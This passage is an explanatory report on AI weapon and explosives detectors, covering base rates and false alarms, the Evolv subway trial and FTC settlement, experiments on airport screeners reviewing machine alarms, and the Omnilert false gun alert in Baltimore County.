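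A European study of 26 February 2026 found the same problem in commercial software that detects firearms and other weapons in X-ray and CT images. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises the findings. The study describes these systems as "data constrained" because developers find it slow and expensive to obtain good images of things that rarely turn up in baggage, such as firearm parts. Vendors make great claims for their products, but independent verification has been difficult. The study recommends creating a European reference library of X-ray and other sensor data for training and testing, and having people who know how traffickers operate help keep the tests up to date.

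The study is about weapons, and the shortage is probably worse for explosives, which fewer laboratories are allowed to handle. A shared library would help developers, but testers would have to withhold part of it. If developers could train on all of it, their products might do well on the library and worse elsewhere.

Secrecy adds to the shortage. John Fortune, who runs a DHS screening programme, told HSToday that few curated images of carry-on bags were available and that developers had to be vetted to see them (*DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool*). DHS has therefore released 250 artificial CT images. Developers can train and test software on them without sensitive operational data (Bordoloi, 2026, *DHS Unveils Synthetic X-Ray Dataset to Advance AI-Powered Airport Screening*).

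Researchers can use the physics of X-rays to make realistic fake images. Wen and colleagues cut a prohibited item out of one image and add it to a harmless bag in another. Simply blending the two images gives the wrong brightness where objects overlap, so their program converts brightness into μx, adds the values and converts the result back. They made 3,000 images this way for a collection of 52,124. *STING-BEE* (2025) describes another method, in which researchers scanned a few threat items in three dimensions, including an explosive, and calculated how each would look from unusual angles. Researchers can use such methods to make more examples of known objects, but not of a device that nobody has thought of.

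Most of the newest public benchmarks test how well software recognises shapes. *CRaFT-XDet*, from November 2026, uses three image collections that date from 2019 to 2021 and cover between five and eight kinds of object. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a larger collection in *XSeg*, with 98,644 images and 30 categories. They started with about 150,000 images and discarded those that were too small and most of those that were too noisy. This filtering is sensible for training, but a checkpoint has to deal with whatever its scanner produces. They also warn that scanners colour their images differently, so software trained on one machine may need costly retraining for another.

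The task in a benchmark matters as much as the score. Gao and colleagues' own program traces the outline of an item after a user clicks on it, so it could do this perfectly and still be unable to find a threat by itself. Wen and colleagues' program comes closer to a screener's job because it locates and names items and answers questions about them. Wen and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier programs on several benchmarks, which is progress but doesn't establish how many threats it would find at a checkpoint.

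### What the published accuracy figures count

For explosives in luggage, the most informative public figures come from experiments that substitute harmless materials for explosives. Wang and colleagues used 188 CT scans of bags containing 446 target objects made of three such materials. They trained their program on half the scans and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Overall, it found around 90% of the targets and raised false alarms on fewer than 20% of the other objects. An outside team also ran it on scans the researchers had never seen, some of which contained new materials.

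The program's task was harder than usual because the researchers changed the target material from one experiment to the next, so the same object could be a threat in one and harmless in another. People decided which materials counted as dangerous, and the program estimated what each object was made of. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier program, which used a fixed definition of a threat, detected 95% of threats with a false alarm rate below 10%.

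Wang and colleagues' false-alarm rates are per object, whereas the similar 20% rate in CASRA's simulation is per bag. If every harmless bag held ten objects, each with an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, 89% of those bags would set one off. The real figure would differ because some bags hold more troublesome objects than others, but the 20% per-object rate would still be a badly wrong estimate of the share of passengers delayed.

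False-alarm rates in airports can also be much higher than in official tests. The National Academies say that TSA knew this when it installed the scanners. One likely reason is that the official test bags, as Martz and Crawford note, contain none of the fragile, perishable or valuable items found in real suitcases. TSA estimated that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

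The National Research Council suggested scanning each bag several times. It illustrated the idea with a scanner assumed to detect 90% of threats and wrongly flag 20% of harmless bags. If staff search a bag only when at least two of three scans raise an alarm, the chance of catching a threat is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%.

| Rule for searching a bag | Threats caught | Harmless bags searched |
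|---|---|---|
| One scan, one alarm | 90% | 20% |
| Two scans, both alarms | 81% | 4% |
| Three scans, at least two alarms | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Five scans, at least three alarms | 99.1% | 5.8% |

The table's figures depend on the scans being independent. The council thought this reasonable because bumps on the conveyor belt would shift the bag between scans. That may remove random errors, but a harmless object as dense as an explosive will still be as dense on the fifth scan. If half of the false alarms come from such objects, the five-scan rule would lead to searches of about 11% of harmless bags instead of 5.8%. A different kind of sensor would help more than repeated CT scans because it could distinguish materials that look alike on CT.

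Governments and manufacturers keep secret many of the figures for equipment in use. Martz and Crawford give the US requirements with letters in place of numbers. A scanner must detect each category of explosive at a rate above x, and all categories at an average rate above y. Daks, a contest entrant, writes in *tsa kaggle* that the rules barred entrants from publishing the body scans.

Some data is missing because nobody compiled it, not because it is secret. When a National Research Council committee studied false alarms in 2008 and 2009, it heard estimates from officials, airports and manufacturers but found no hard data for the system as a whole beyond estimates of the overall rate. The scanners were recording their alarms, but nobody was comprehensively collecting and analysing the records.

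## How often an alarm is right when attackers are rare

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how rare attackers are as well as on the detector's error rates. When attackers are very rare, nearly all alarms are false, even from an excellent detector. A guard therefore could not tell from error rates alone how likely an alarm was to be correct, even if governments published all the rates they now keep secret.

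### One attacker in ten million

Call the detection rate s, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. If N people pass the detector, pN of them are attackers, and spN of those set off the alarm. The other (1 − p)N people are harmless, and f(1 − p)N of them set it off too. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value. N cancels out, which leaves

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

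Suppose one person in ten million is an attacker, and a detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it screens ten million people, it will probably flag the attacker, along with about 100,000 people who are not attackers. Because it misses 1% of attackers, it averages about 101,000 false alarms for each true one.

The 99% figure is the share of attackers who set off the alarm. To judge how likely a flagged person is to be an attacker, the guard needs the share of alarms that attackers set off, which can be much lower when attackers are rare.

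The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make the positive predictive value almost ten times higher, while perfect detection would barely change it. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the detector could flag only about one harmless person in ten million. False alarms are fairly easy to measure because harmless people are plentiful. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post about software that searches private messages for signs of crime, suggests adjusting the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable, then running the software on known criminal messages to see how many it flags. It also recommends that governments report their false-alarm rates.

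*100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the problems with software meant to predict terrorism. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security writer Bruce Schneier imagines a system that sifts a trillion phone calls, purchases and other events, ten of which belong to real plots. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it raises a billion false alarms for every plot it finds, and the police have 27 million leads to investigate every day. Schneier concludes that such rarity makes even accurate systems "useless", which goes too far because the police can consider alarms together, and several about the same person can add up to strong evidence.

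### How evidence adds up

The calculation is easier with odds. In the example, the odds that a random person is an attacker are about 1 to 10 million. An attacker is 99 times as likely as a harmless person to set off the alarm (99% against 1%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 99. If the same person then sets off an independent detector of the same quality, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 99 again.

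| Independent alarms | Odds that the person is an attacker | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000,000 | 0.00001% |
| One | 1 to 101,000 | 0.001% |
| Two | 1 to 1,020 | 0.1% |
| Three | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Four | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |

It takes four alarms to make an attack more likely than not. A test that raises no alarm divides the odds of an attack by 99, so three alarms and one clear result give the same odds as two alarms.

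This all requires the tests to be independent. Harmless people who set off the first alarm must be no more likely than other harmless people to set off the second, and the same must be true among attackers. Repeated scans with the same kind of sensor usually aren't independent, as with the baggage scanners. If half of the false alarms come from harmless objects that set off the scanner every time, a second alarm only about doubles the odds, and they never get better than about 1 to 50,000 however often the guards repeat the scan.

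Shared training data causes the same problem less obviously. If two programs learned from the same pictures, with many rifles and hardly any camera tripods, both may mistake a tripod for a rifle, even if they run on different cameras. Two matching alarms are then little stronger evidence than one. The second alarm may still add some evidence, since Malof and colleagues improved detection by combining four programs that used the same road radar.

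Intelligence received before a scan changes the odds that an alarm is right. Suppose a trustworthy informant reports that one of the 500 passengers on a flight has a bomb. The base rate on that flight is then 1 in 500, and a single alarm gives a 17% chance that the flagged passenger is the bomber. A second independent alarm for the same passenger raises the chance to 95%. If such informants are right only half the time, the first alarm gives a 9% chance. The tip-off must also be independent of the alarms. If analysts picked out the flight because similar software had already flagged the passenger, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

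The polygraph, or lie detector, is more likely to be right when it flags a crime suspect than when it flags a government employee being screened for spying. A detective questioning a few suspects may have good reason to think that one of them is guilty, while almost no government employees are spies. Most of the evidence for the polygraph comes from investigations of particular crimes, where it can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advises the US government not to rely on it when screening employees for spies.

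### A weapons scanner in the subway

Weapons are much more common than attackers, so an alarm from a weapons scanner is more likely to be right than one from an equally accurate detector of attackers. Express, a walk-through scanner made by the Massachusetts company Evolv, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). A guard could not find a knife by studying the field measurements, but can search anyone who sets off the alarm.

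New York police tried the scanner at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024) reports 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmless riders set off an alarm? | 118 of about 2,737 | 4.3% |
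| How many alarms led to a knife? | 12 of 130 | 9% |
| How many alarms led to a gun? | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| How many of the weapons did the scanner detect? | 12 of an unknown number | Unknown |

The 9% figure may be too high. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or tools such as pocket knives, which riders may carry. If only three were illegal, about 2% of the alarms found an illegal weapon.

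People quoted very different error rates from these results, all calculated correctly. The police gave 4.29%, the share of all scans that were false alarms. An opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gave 90%, the share of alarms that were false. The police's figure is the relevant one for a rider wondering how often the scanner will stop him for nothing, and the 90% is the relevant one for an officer about to search someone.

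Neither percentage measures how many weapons the scanner missed. The other 2,619 scans raised no alarm, and the police reported no searches of those riders. If none of them had a weapon, the scanner's detection rate was 100%. If 12 of them did, the rate was 50%. If one in a hundred did, the rate was below a third.

Sommerfeldt reports in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that the hedge fund Stoic Point, an Evolv investor, declared that the trial "had zero guns pass thru", which nobody could know. Finding no guns also does not prove that the trial was "objectively a failure", as the Legal Aid Society called it. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a 76% chance of finding none in so few scans. Riders could also decline the scan and use another turnstile, so those scanned may have been less likely than other riders to be armed.

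The modest number of false alarms led Donald Maye of IPVM, which has tested Evolv's scanners, to suspect that the police had chosen a low sensitivity, which raises the risk of missing weapons. Evolv's chief executive had told investors that subways were not "a good use-case". More than three million people ride the subway daily. Scanning three million of them once a day at the trial's false-alarm rate would produce about 129,000 false alarms daily.

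Evolv (2026) reports having screened more than four billion people since 2019, and says customers have tagged over 1.7 million weapons since 2021. This gives a rough base rate outside the subway of one weapon for every 2,400 people, though missed weapons would make the true rate higher. If a scanner caught every weapon but had the subway's false-alarm rate, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Few of the people carrying those weapons can have been planning an attack, so the share of alarms that identify an attacker must be much smaller.

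### The case against Evolv's advertising

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint accusing Evolv of deceiving customers. The FTC says Evolv advertised a scanner that would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools had the scanners. According to the complaint, the scanners missed weapons several times and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. After a stabbing at one school, officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

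With one weapon for every 2,400 people, a false-alarm rate of 50% means about 1,200 needless searches for each weapon, even if the scanner catches every weapon. The school would be searching half its pupils, which a scanner is meant to avoid.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the settlement, which a federal magistrate judge signed on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing, but Evolv may still make claims on these subjects if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. The EFF, a digital rights group, misread this as a ban on all such claims. The order does not require Evolv to publish its error rates.

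Ferguson, one of the five commissioners who voted for the settlement, described a second charge, about testing, in a separate statement. Evolv had advertised a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". The complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences. If so, the seller influenced a test that customers thought was independent.

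The order also lets some schools cancel their contracts, which Ferguson said was at the "very edge" of the FTC's authority. The law the FTC used lets it stop continuing violations but not obtain refunds for past ones. He accepted the provision because it released the schools only from future payments. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but objected that the provision rewrote contracts without authority from Congress.

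Evolv disagreed with the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, says that the inquiry was about past marketing and that the FTC did not dispute that the scanners basically work. The order leaves the scanners in use and imposes no fine. But the complaint alleges that the marketing overstated how well the scanners worked.

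Evolv (2025) reports that 60 of the 65 schools that could cancel kept their contracts, and four of the 65 bought more scanners. The schools that stayed evidently found the false alarms tolerable. Their decision to stay is much weaker evidence about how well the scanners detect weapons, because a school that does not search pupils who pass will seldom learn what the scanner missed.

Investors had also sued Evolv, claiming that it misled the market about its main product, testing and accounting. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports the settlement. The court gave preliminary approval on 16 April 2026, according to KTMC's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. The company has kept growing, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026)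 reports that it added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

### How certain is certain enough

If a search takes a minute or two, ten searches may be justified to find one knife, so Evolv's supporters can reasonably defend the system even though nine alarms in ten were false. A low positive predictive value is acceptable when the response to an alarm imposes little burden and is easy to undo.

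Suppose acting on a true alarm prevents an amount of harm B, and acting on a false one causes an amount of harm C. If the alarm has probability q of being right, acting on it prevents qB of harm on average and causes (1 − q)C. Acting therefore does more good than harm when q is greater than C / (B + C), which means there are fewer than B/C false alarms for each true one.

By this standard, even the detector with 101,000 false alarms for each true one could be worth having. If each false alarm led to a five-minute search, travellers would spend about 8,400 hours being searched for each attacker caught, or roughly four working years for one person. Staff time might double that. Many people would think the searches well worthwhile if they stopped someone from boarding an aircraft with a bomb.

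Small inconveniences can still add up. A commuter who went through the subway scanner 240 times a year would set off about ten false alarms at the trial's average rate, and someone who carried an object that triggers the scanner might set one off every morning. The equipment also costs money. NBC Chicago reports that a school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million installing Evolv scanners at five high schools, and that the district's data showed five knives detected. That is more than $500,000 per knife, although the count leaves out any weapons that pupils left at home because of the scanners.

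A minor response to an alarm can also become dangerous. In Baltimore County, software monitoring a school's cameras flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun, and police drew their guns on four teenagers who were waiting for a ride home after football practice (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). Their lawsuit alleges that the school system had no protocols to protect students from false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The EFF had warned in its comments on Evolv that telling officers to expect an armed person could get an unarmed person killed. C should include that risk, even if most false alarms end with an apology.

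The alert came with "90% confidence", according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). A confidence score is not a positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are right. Suppose developers tuned a program on a set of pictures, half of which showed guns, so that a score of 90% meant 9-to-1 odds of a gun in that set. If only one in 100,000 objects in view at a school is a gun, the same score there means odds of about 1 to 11,000.

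When the response is a strike on a car, C is measured in lives. Suppose a car bomb would kill 20 people, and destroying a harmless car kills two. If only deaths count, a strike is expected to save more lives than it takes once the chance of a bomb exceeds 2/22, or about 9%. Soldiers following that rule could destroy almost ten harmless cars for every car bomb. The rule also ignores the legal presumption that people are civilians when there is doubt, and any moral difference between killing people and failing to save them.

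The calculation assumes that soldiers must either strike or do nothing. If stopping the car at a distance would save 19 of the 20 people, a strike would save only one more, so the chance of a bomb would have to exceed two in three to justify it.

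## Whether human review improves an alarm the reviewer cannot assess

When most alarms are false, having a person review each one before anybody acts on it helps only if the reviewer can tell which alarms are true.

Suppose a baggage scanner raises 1,000 alarms, and 300 of the flagged bags contain explosives. A reviewer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones clears half of them, which is no better than choosing at random. On average, the reviewer clears 150 true alarms and 350 false ones. The airport then has 500 bags to search instead of 1,000, but the share of correct alarms is still 30%, and 150 bags containing explosives have gone through.

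Raising the scanner's threshold would work better than guessing, because the scanner's scores contain some information about which alarms are weak. In CASRA's simulation, the higher threshold cut the detection rate from 86% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. Applied to these 1,000 alarms, it would keep about 209 true alarms and 175 false ones, so the airport would find more bombs than with the coin and search fewer bags.

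A reviewer who is guessing also has no reason to treat any two alarms differently, because as far as they know, each has a 30% chance of being right. They should send all 1,000 bags to be searched if that chance is high enough to justify a search, and none otherwise. Clearing half makes sense only when there aren't enough staff to search them all.

Most reviewers can see something useful in the evidence. If a reviewer accepts a share *a* of the true alarms and a share *b* of the false ones, the odds that an accepted alarm is right are *a/b* times what they were before. Review therefore raises the share of correct alarms whenever *a* is greater than *b*. But review cannot increase the number of bombs found in flagged bags, because the reviewer can only dismiss alarms the machine has already raised. People can add to the machine's detections only by finding bombs in bags it did not flag.

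### Ignoring alarms that are true

Some countries ask airport screeners to resolve explosives alarms from the X-ray image. To test how well screeners do this, researchers in Switzerland gave 122 of them a simulated screening task (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*). The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, meaning explosive material without the other parts of a bomb. Red frames marked areas that might contain explosives.

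According to CASRA, the experiment simulated three machines. Two used the lower and higher thresholds compared above, and the one with the lower threshold was much like equipment then in use. The third represented a detector that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk. It flagged 21% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags.

Screeners using the machine with a 20% false-alarm rate ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. As a result, the screeners and the machine together found fewer bare explosives than the machine had flagged by itself. After many false alarms, people start to ignore even true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

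The screeners still accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not guessing. They cleared so many of the false alarms that they sent about as many harmless bags to be searched with this machine as with the other two. They had also learned to recognise the parts of complete bombs, and they found between 79% and 88% of these bombs with every machine, including the one that flagged only 21% of explosives.

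Screeners accepted alarms more often from machines whose alarms were more often right. They accepted 48% of alarms from the machine whose alarms were right half the time, and 28% and 32% from the two whose alarms were right 30% of the time. A screener who judged every alarm perfectly would have accepted similar shares, but these screeners accepted many false alarms and cleared many true ones.

The results may be worse at a real checkpoint. Even with inserted test images and dummy bombs, only about 4–8% of alarms from such a machine would be right. If screeners accepted only that share of alarms, they would clear more than nine in ten. That guess goes far beyond the settings the researchers tested, but it is a reason not to treat the laboratory result as a worst case. Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions whenever fewer than half of a machine's alarms are right,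 and CASRA says the instruction should be to send every flagged bag to be searched.

### When the image gets harder to read

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) made the task harder by putting the bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices, which hide many of the parts that screeners look for. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays without a machine's help, a second saw them in separate trays with its help, and a third had its help but saw the devices in packed bags. The researchers analysed 98 of the 100 screeners tested, because two had received the same identification number by mistake.

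The machine flagged 12 of the 16 bombs each screener saw, along with 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were right. The researchers told the screeners its error rates and let them practise on 56 images with feedback. The screeners then had up to 15 seconds for each image, a limit that many airports use.

Screeners accepted 58% of the true alarms and 13% of the false ones when the devices were in trays, and 46% and 8% when the devices were in packed bags. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 alarms in the earlier example. Its rows come from different tests, so they can be compared only roughly.

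| What happens to the 1,000 alarms | True alarms kept, of 300 | False alarms kept, of 700 | Share of kept alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff search every flagged bag | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| A guessing reviewer clears half | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| The machine uses a higher threshold | 209 | 175 | 54% |
| Screeners review devices in trays | 174 | 91 | 66% |
| Screeners review devices in packed bags | 138 | 56 | 71% |

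The screeners more than doubled the share of correct alarms (last column), but they also cleared 126 bombs in one case and 162 in the other. Searching every flagged bag would have found those bombs, with five or six extra searches for each. A real checkpoint would need many more searches per bomb because bombs are much rarer there.

Screeners looking at packed bags accepted fewer true alarms and fewer false ones, although the difference for false alarms could have been chance. So when the evidence was harder to judge, they tended to clear the alarm, whereas a cautious reviewer would have had the bag opened.

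The screeners also cleared most of the images in which the machine had left a bomb unmarked, and did so more often with packed bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on the machine, since people may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that a bag is safe. Harder images probably explain some of the misses too, because a screener who cannot see a bomb will miss it with or without a machine.

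After the task, 59 of the screeners who had worked with the machine filled in a questionnaire about its trustworthiness. Their answers had no significant relationship with how often they followed it, so asking staff whether they trust their equipment would not have revealed how much they relied on it.

### What people add

Screeners found more bombs than the machine did in a later experiment, in which the bombs were easier to recognise. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of the 112 or 115 screeners they recruited (the paper gives both numbers). The machine flagged 75% of the bombs, and the screeners found between 90% and 93%. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least three-fifths of the bombs the machine did not flag.

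This result is very different from that of the electronics experiment, where people and machine together did worse than the machine alone. This time the bombs had recognisable parts, and 60% of the alarms were right instead of about a quarter. Either change could explain the improvement, and because both changed at once, the two experiments cannot show which mattered more.

The 2025 experiment mainly tested what happens when a machine marks the wrong place. Each screener saw 32 incorrect alarms for explosives. For one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. For another, all were on bags that contained a gun or knife outside the red frame. A third group saw half of each.

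The share of knives that screeners missed rose by about eight percentage points when some of the frames were in the wrong place. The effect on guns was smaller and less consistent. A frame draws the eye, and a screener who finds nothing in it may stop searching too soon. The group whose wrong frames were split evenly between bags with and without a gun or knife did no better than the group whose wrong frames were all on bags with one. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group may have learned that a wrong frame meant there was something else to find.

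Eight points may be an underestimate. The researchers excluded seven screeners whose detection rates were unusually low, and nearly a quarter of the images contained a prohibited item. At airports only 2–4% do, even counting test images, and people tend to miss a larger share of prohibited items when those items are rarer. An earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found a much larger effect in students, who missed most of the knives when the machine had marked the wrong place. But the images were greyscale, and colour makes prohibited items easier to spot.

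Experience also affects how much a machine helps. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives, and half of each group could switch on a detection aid. The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. The screeners already knew what guns and knives look like on an X-ray, so the aid gave them little new information.

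### Leaving the choice of bags to the machine

If reviewers clear true alarms, an airport can remove the review and make the machine's decision final. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three arrangements in experiments with screeners from two international airports: screeners worked without a machine, they judged the machine's alarms on the screen, or the machine's decision was final. The last arrangement detected the most, with slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

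The machine helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, since they were already good at finding complete bombs. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find both. Bare explosives are closer to evidence people cannot evaluate, so it makes sense that even experts benefited from help with them.

Leaving the decision to the machine is less drastic than it sounds, because the machine only selects which bags somebody will open. Whoever opens a bag then finds out whether it contains a bomb.

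Huegli and colleagues reached the same recommendation from the electronics experiment. They considered four procedures, depending on whether passengers take devices out of their bags and whether flagged bags go to a screener's screen or straight to a search. They advised against resolving alarms on screen, whether or not devices are taken out. However, they tested only the on-screen procedures. Their case for going straight to a search depends on comparing the screeners with the machine's own detection rate and assuming that a search would find whatever the machine had flagged. Hättenschwiler and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because they compared the two kinds of decision directly.

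The best argument for on-screen review is that searching a fifth of all bags is impractical, though CASRA thinks airports could search 5% without hiring more staff. In 2021, CASRA reported that some newer machines had false-alarm rates below 10%, and that airports and manufacturers expected the rates for CT scanners to fall below 5%. As false alarms become rarer, letting people cancel them becomes less useful.

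These researchers all want screeners to keep searching the images for guns, knives and bombs that the machine has missed, and to lose only the power to overrule an alarm. Under alarm-only viewing, screeners would see only the images that raised an alarm, so they would no longer find the weapons the machine missed in the other images.

### Agreeing with the machine too easily

People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, which psychologists call automation bias. The same person can show both this bias and the cry-wolf effect with the same machine. They may start to ignore alarms if most are false, and they may stop searching bags that don't set off an alarm if the machine rarely misses anything. In their review of earlier work, Huegli and colleagues find that both problems grow as tasks get harder. In one simulated military task, for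 example, people noticed the machine's errors more easily when the pictures were clear.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience gave some protection, but wrong suggestions still misled these specialists about images they were trained to read.

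General familiarity with AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

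In the 2019 experiment with certified screeners and students, the screeners followed the aid's recommendations more often than the students did, although they rated it no more trustworthy. The screeners may have deferred to the aid, or they may have spotted the gun themselves and agreed with a correct alarm. To tell the difference, researchers have to look separately at how people respond when the aid is wrong.

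CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment with software that highlights guns and knives. The experiment tests how much a correct highlight improves detection, whether the software's misses do harm, and whether screeners concentrate less when they have its help. Eye movements can show whether a screener who missed a knife never looked at it or looked at it and thought it harmless. More training might help in the second case but would do little in the first. CASRA has promised to share the results once it has analysed the data.

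*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to gain when people outperformed the AI and to lose when the AI outperformed people. Decision tasks tended to produce losses, while tasks that involved creating something were more promising.

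The Swiss experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Screeners improved on the machine's results when bombs had parts they could recognise, and worsened them for bare explosives and bombs hidden in electronics. When people cannot evaluate the evidence at all, a working machine is almost by definition better at it than they are. A reviewer could still help by knowing something the sensor does not measure, such as who owns the car.

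*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), an essay on military AI, argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security". Kahn gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The pilots watch and remain responsible for the aircraft, but the computer flies the launch more safely than they can, so their corrections would make a crash more likely.

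The example shows that taking away a person's control can be safer. But the Navy has done many launches and learns within seconds whether each one has gone well, while an army using a bomb detector in a new town has no such record. Kahn recommends testing, training and clear procedures for the people who use these systems. These would also have been useful in Baltimore County.

### A false alarm that people could judge

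In October 2025, school software flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun. The evidence was a picture that anyone could evaluate. Staff saw no gun in it and cancelled the alert, but police still handcuffed the student.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software, made by Omnilert, sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal of Kenwood High School reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officers arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

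Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation had no effect. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation that quotes the findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on the picture on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

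Taki Allen, the sixteen-year-old holding the crisps, said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Not everyone who looked at the picture judged it correctly. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff review alerts before passing them to schools. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four teenagers who are suing, alleges in *Omnilert Litigation* that these reviewers missed the error, and somebody evidently did let the alert through. The principal then examined the same footage and still reported it. So the evidence was clear enough for trained staff to correct the mistake within two minutes, but not clear enough to ensure that everyone would.

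To cancel the alert, the safety officials only had to see that Allen was not holding a gun. They did not have to understand why the software had flagged him, which is still disputed. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the trigger was the position and angle of Allen's hand, holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

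The inspector general also found that the software had shown no racial bias, and noted that it does not use a person's race. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, so settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups.

Review seems to have worked in most other cases. The Banner reports that the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required them to call the police. Without review, officers could have been sent to schools thousands of times. It is unclear from this figure how many of the cancelled alerts involved real guns, though reviewers can more easily avoid that mistake when the evidence is a photograph.

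The weak point in this case was the number of people who could act on an alert. Five school employees and ten police employees received it, but only a few were responsible for confirming or cancelling it, and the rest were meant to receive it for information. If each of the 15 had a 1% chance of wrongly calling the police about a false alert, and they decided independently, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of them would call. Adding reviewers makes harm from a false alarm more likely when any one of them can set off the response, and less likely only if they must agree before anyone responds.

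The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but nobody produced attendance records to confirm it. The school system accepted the recommendations and says it retrained all administrators in November 2025. The teenagers' lawyers also want cancellations to go automatically into the police dispatch system, so that a dispatcher can check whether an alert is still active before sending armed officers.

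## Whether a detector can be verified without being understood

If reviewing alarms on a screen often makes the results worse, people need another reason to trust a detector. A good test can provide one without anyone knowing how the detector works. Testers hide known items at random, keep the operator from learning where they are, and compare the number found with the number expected from guessing.

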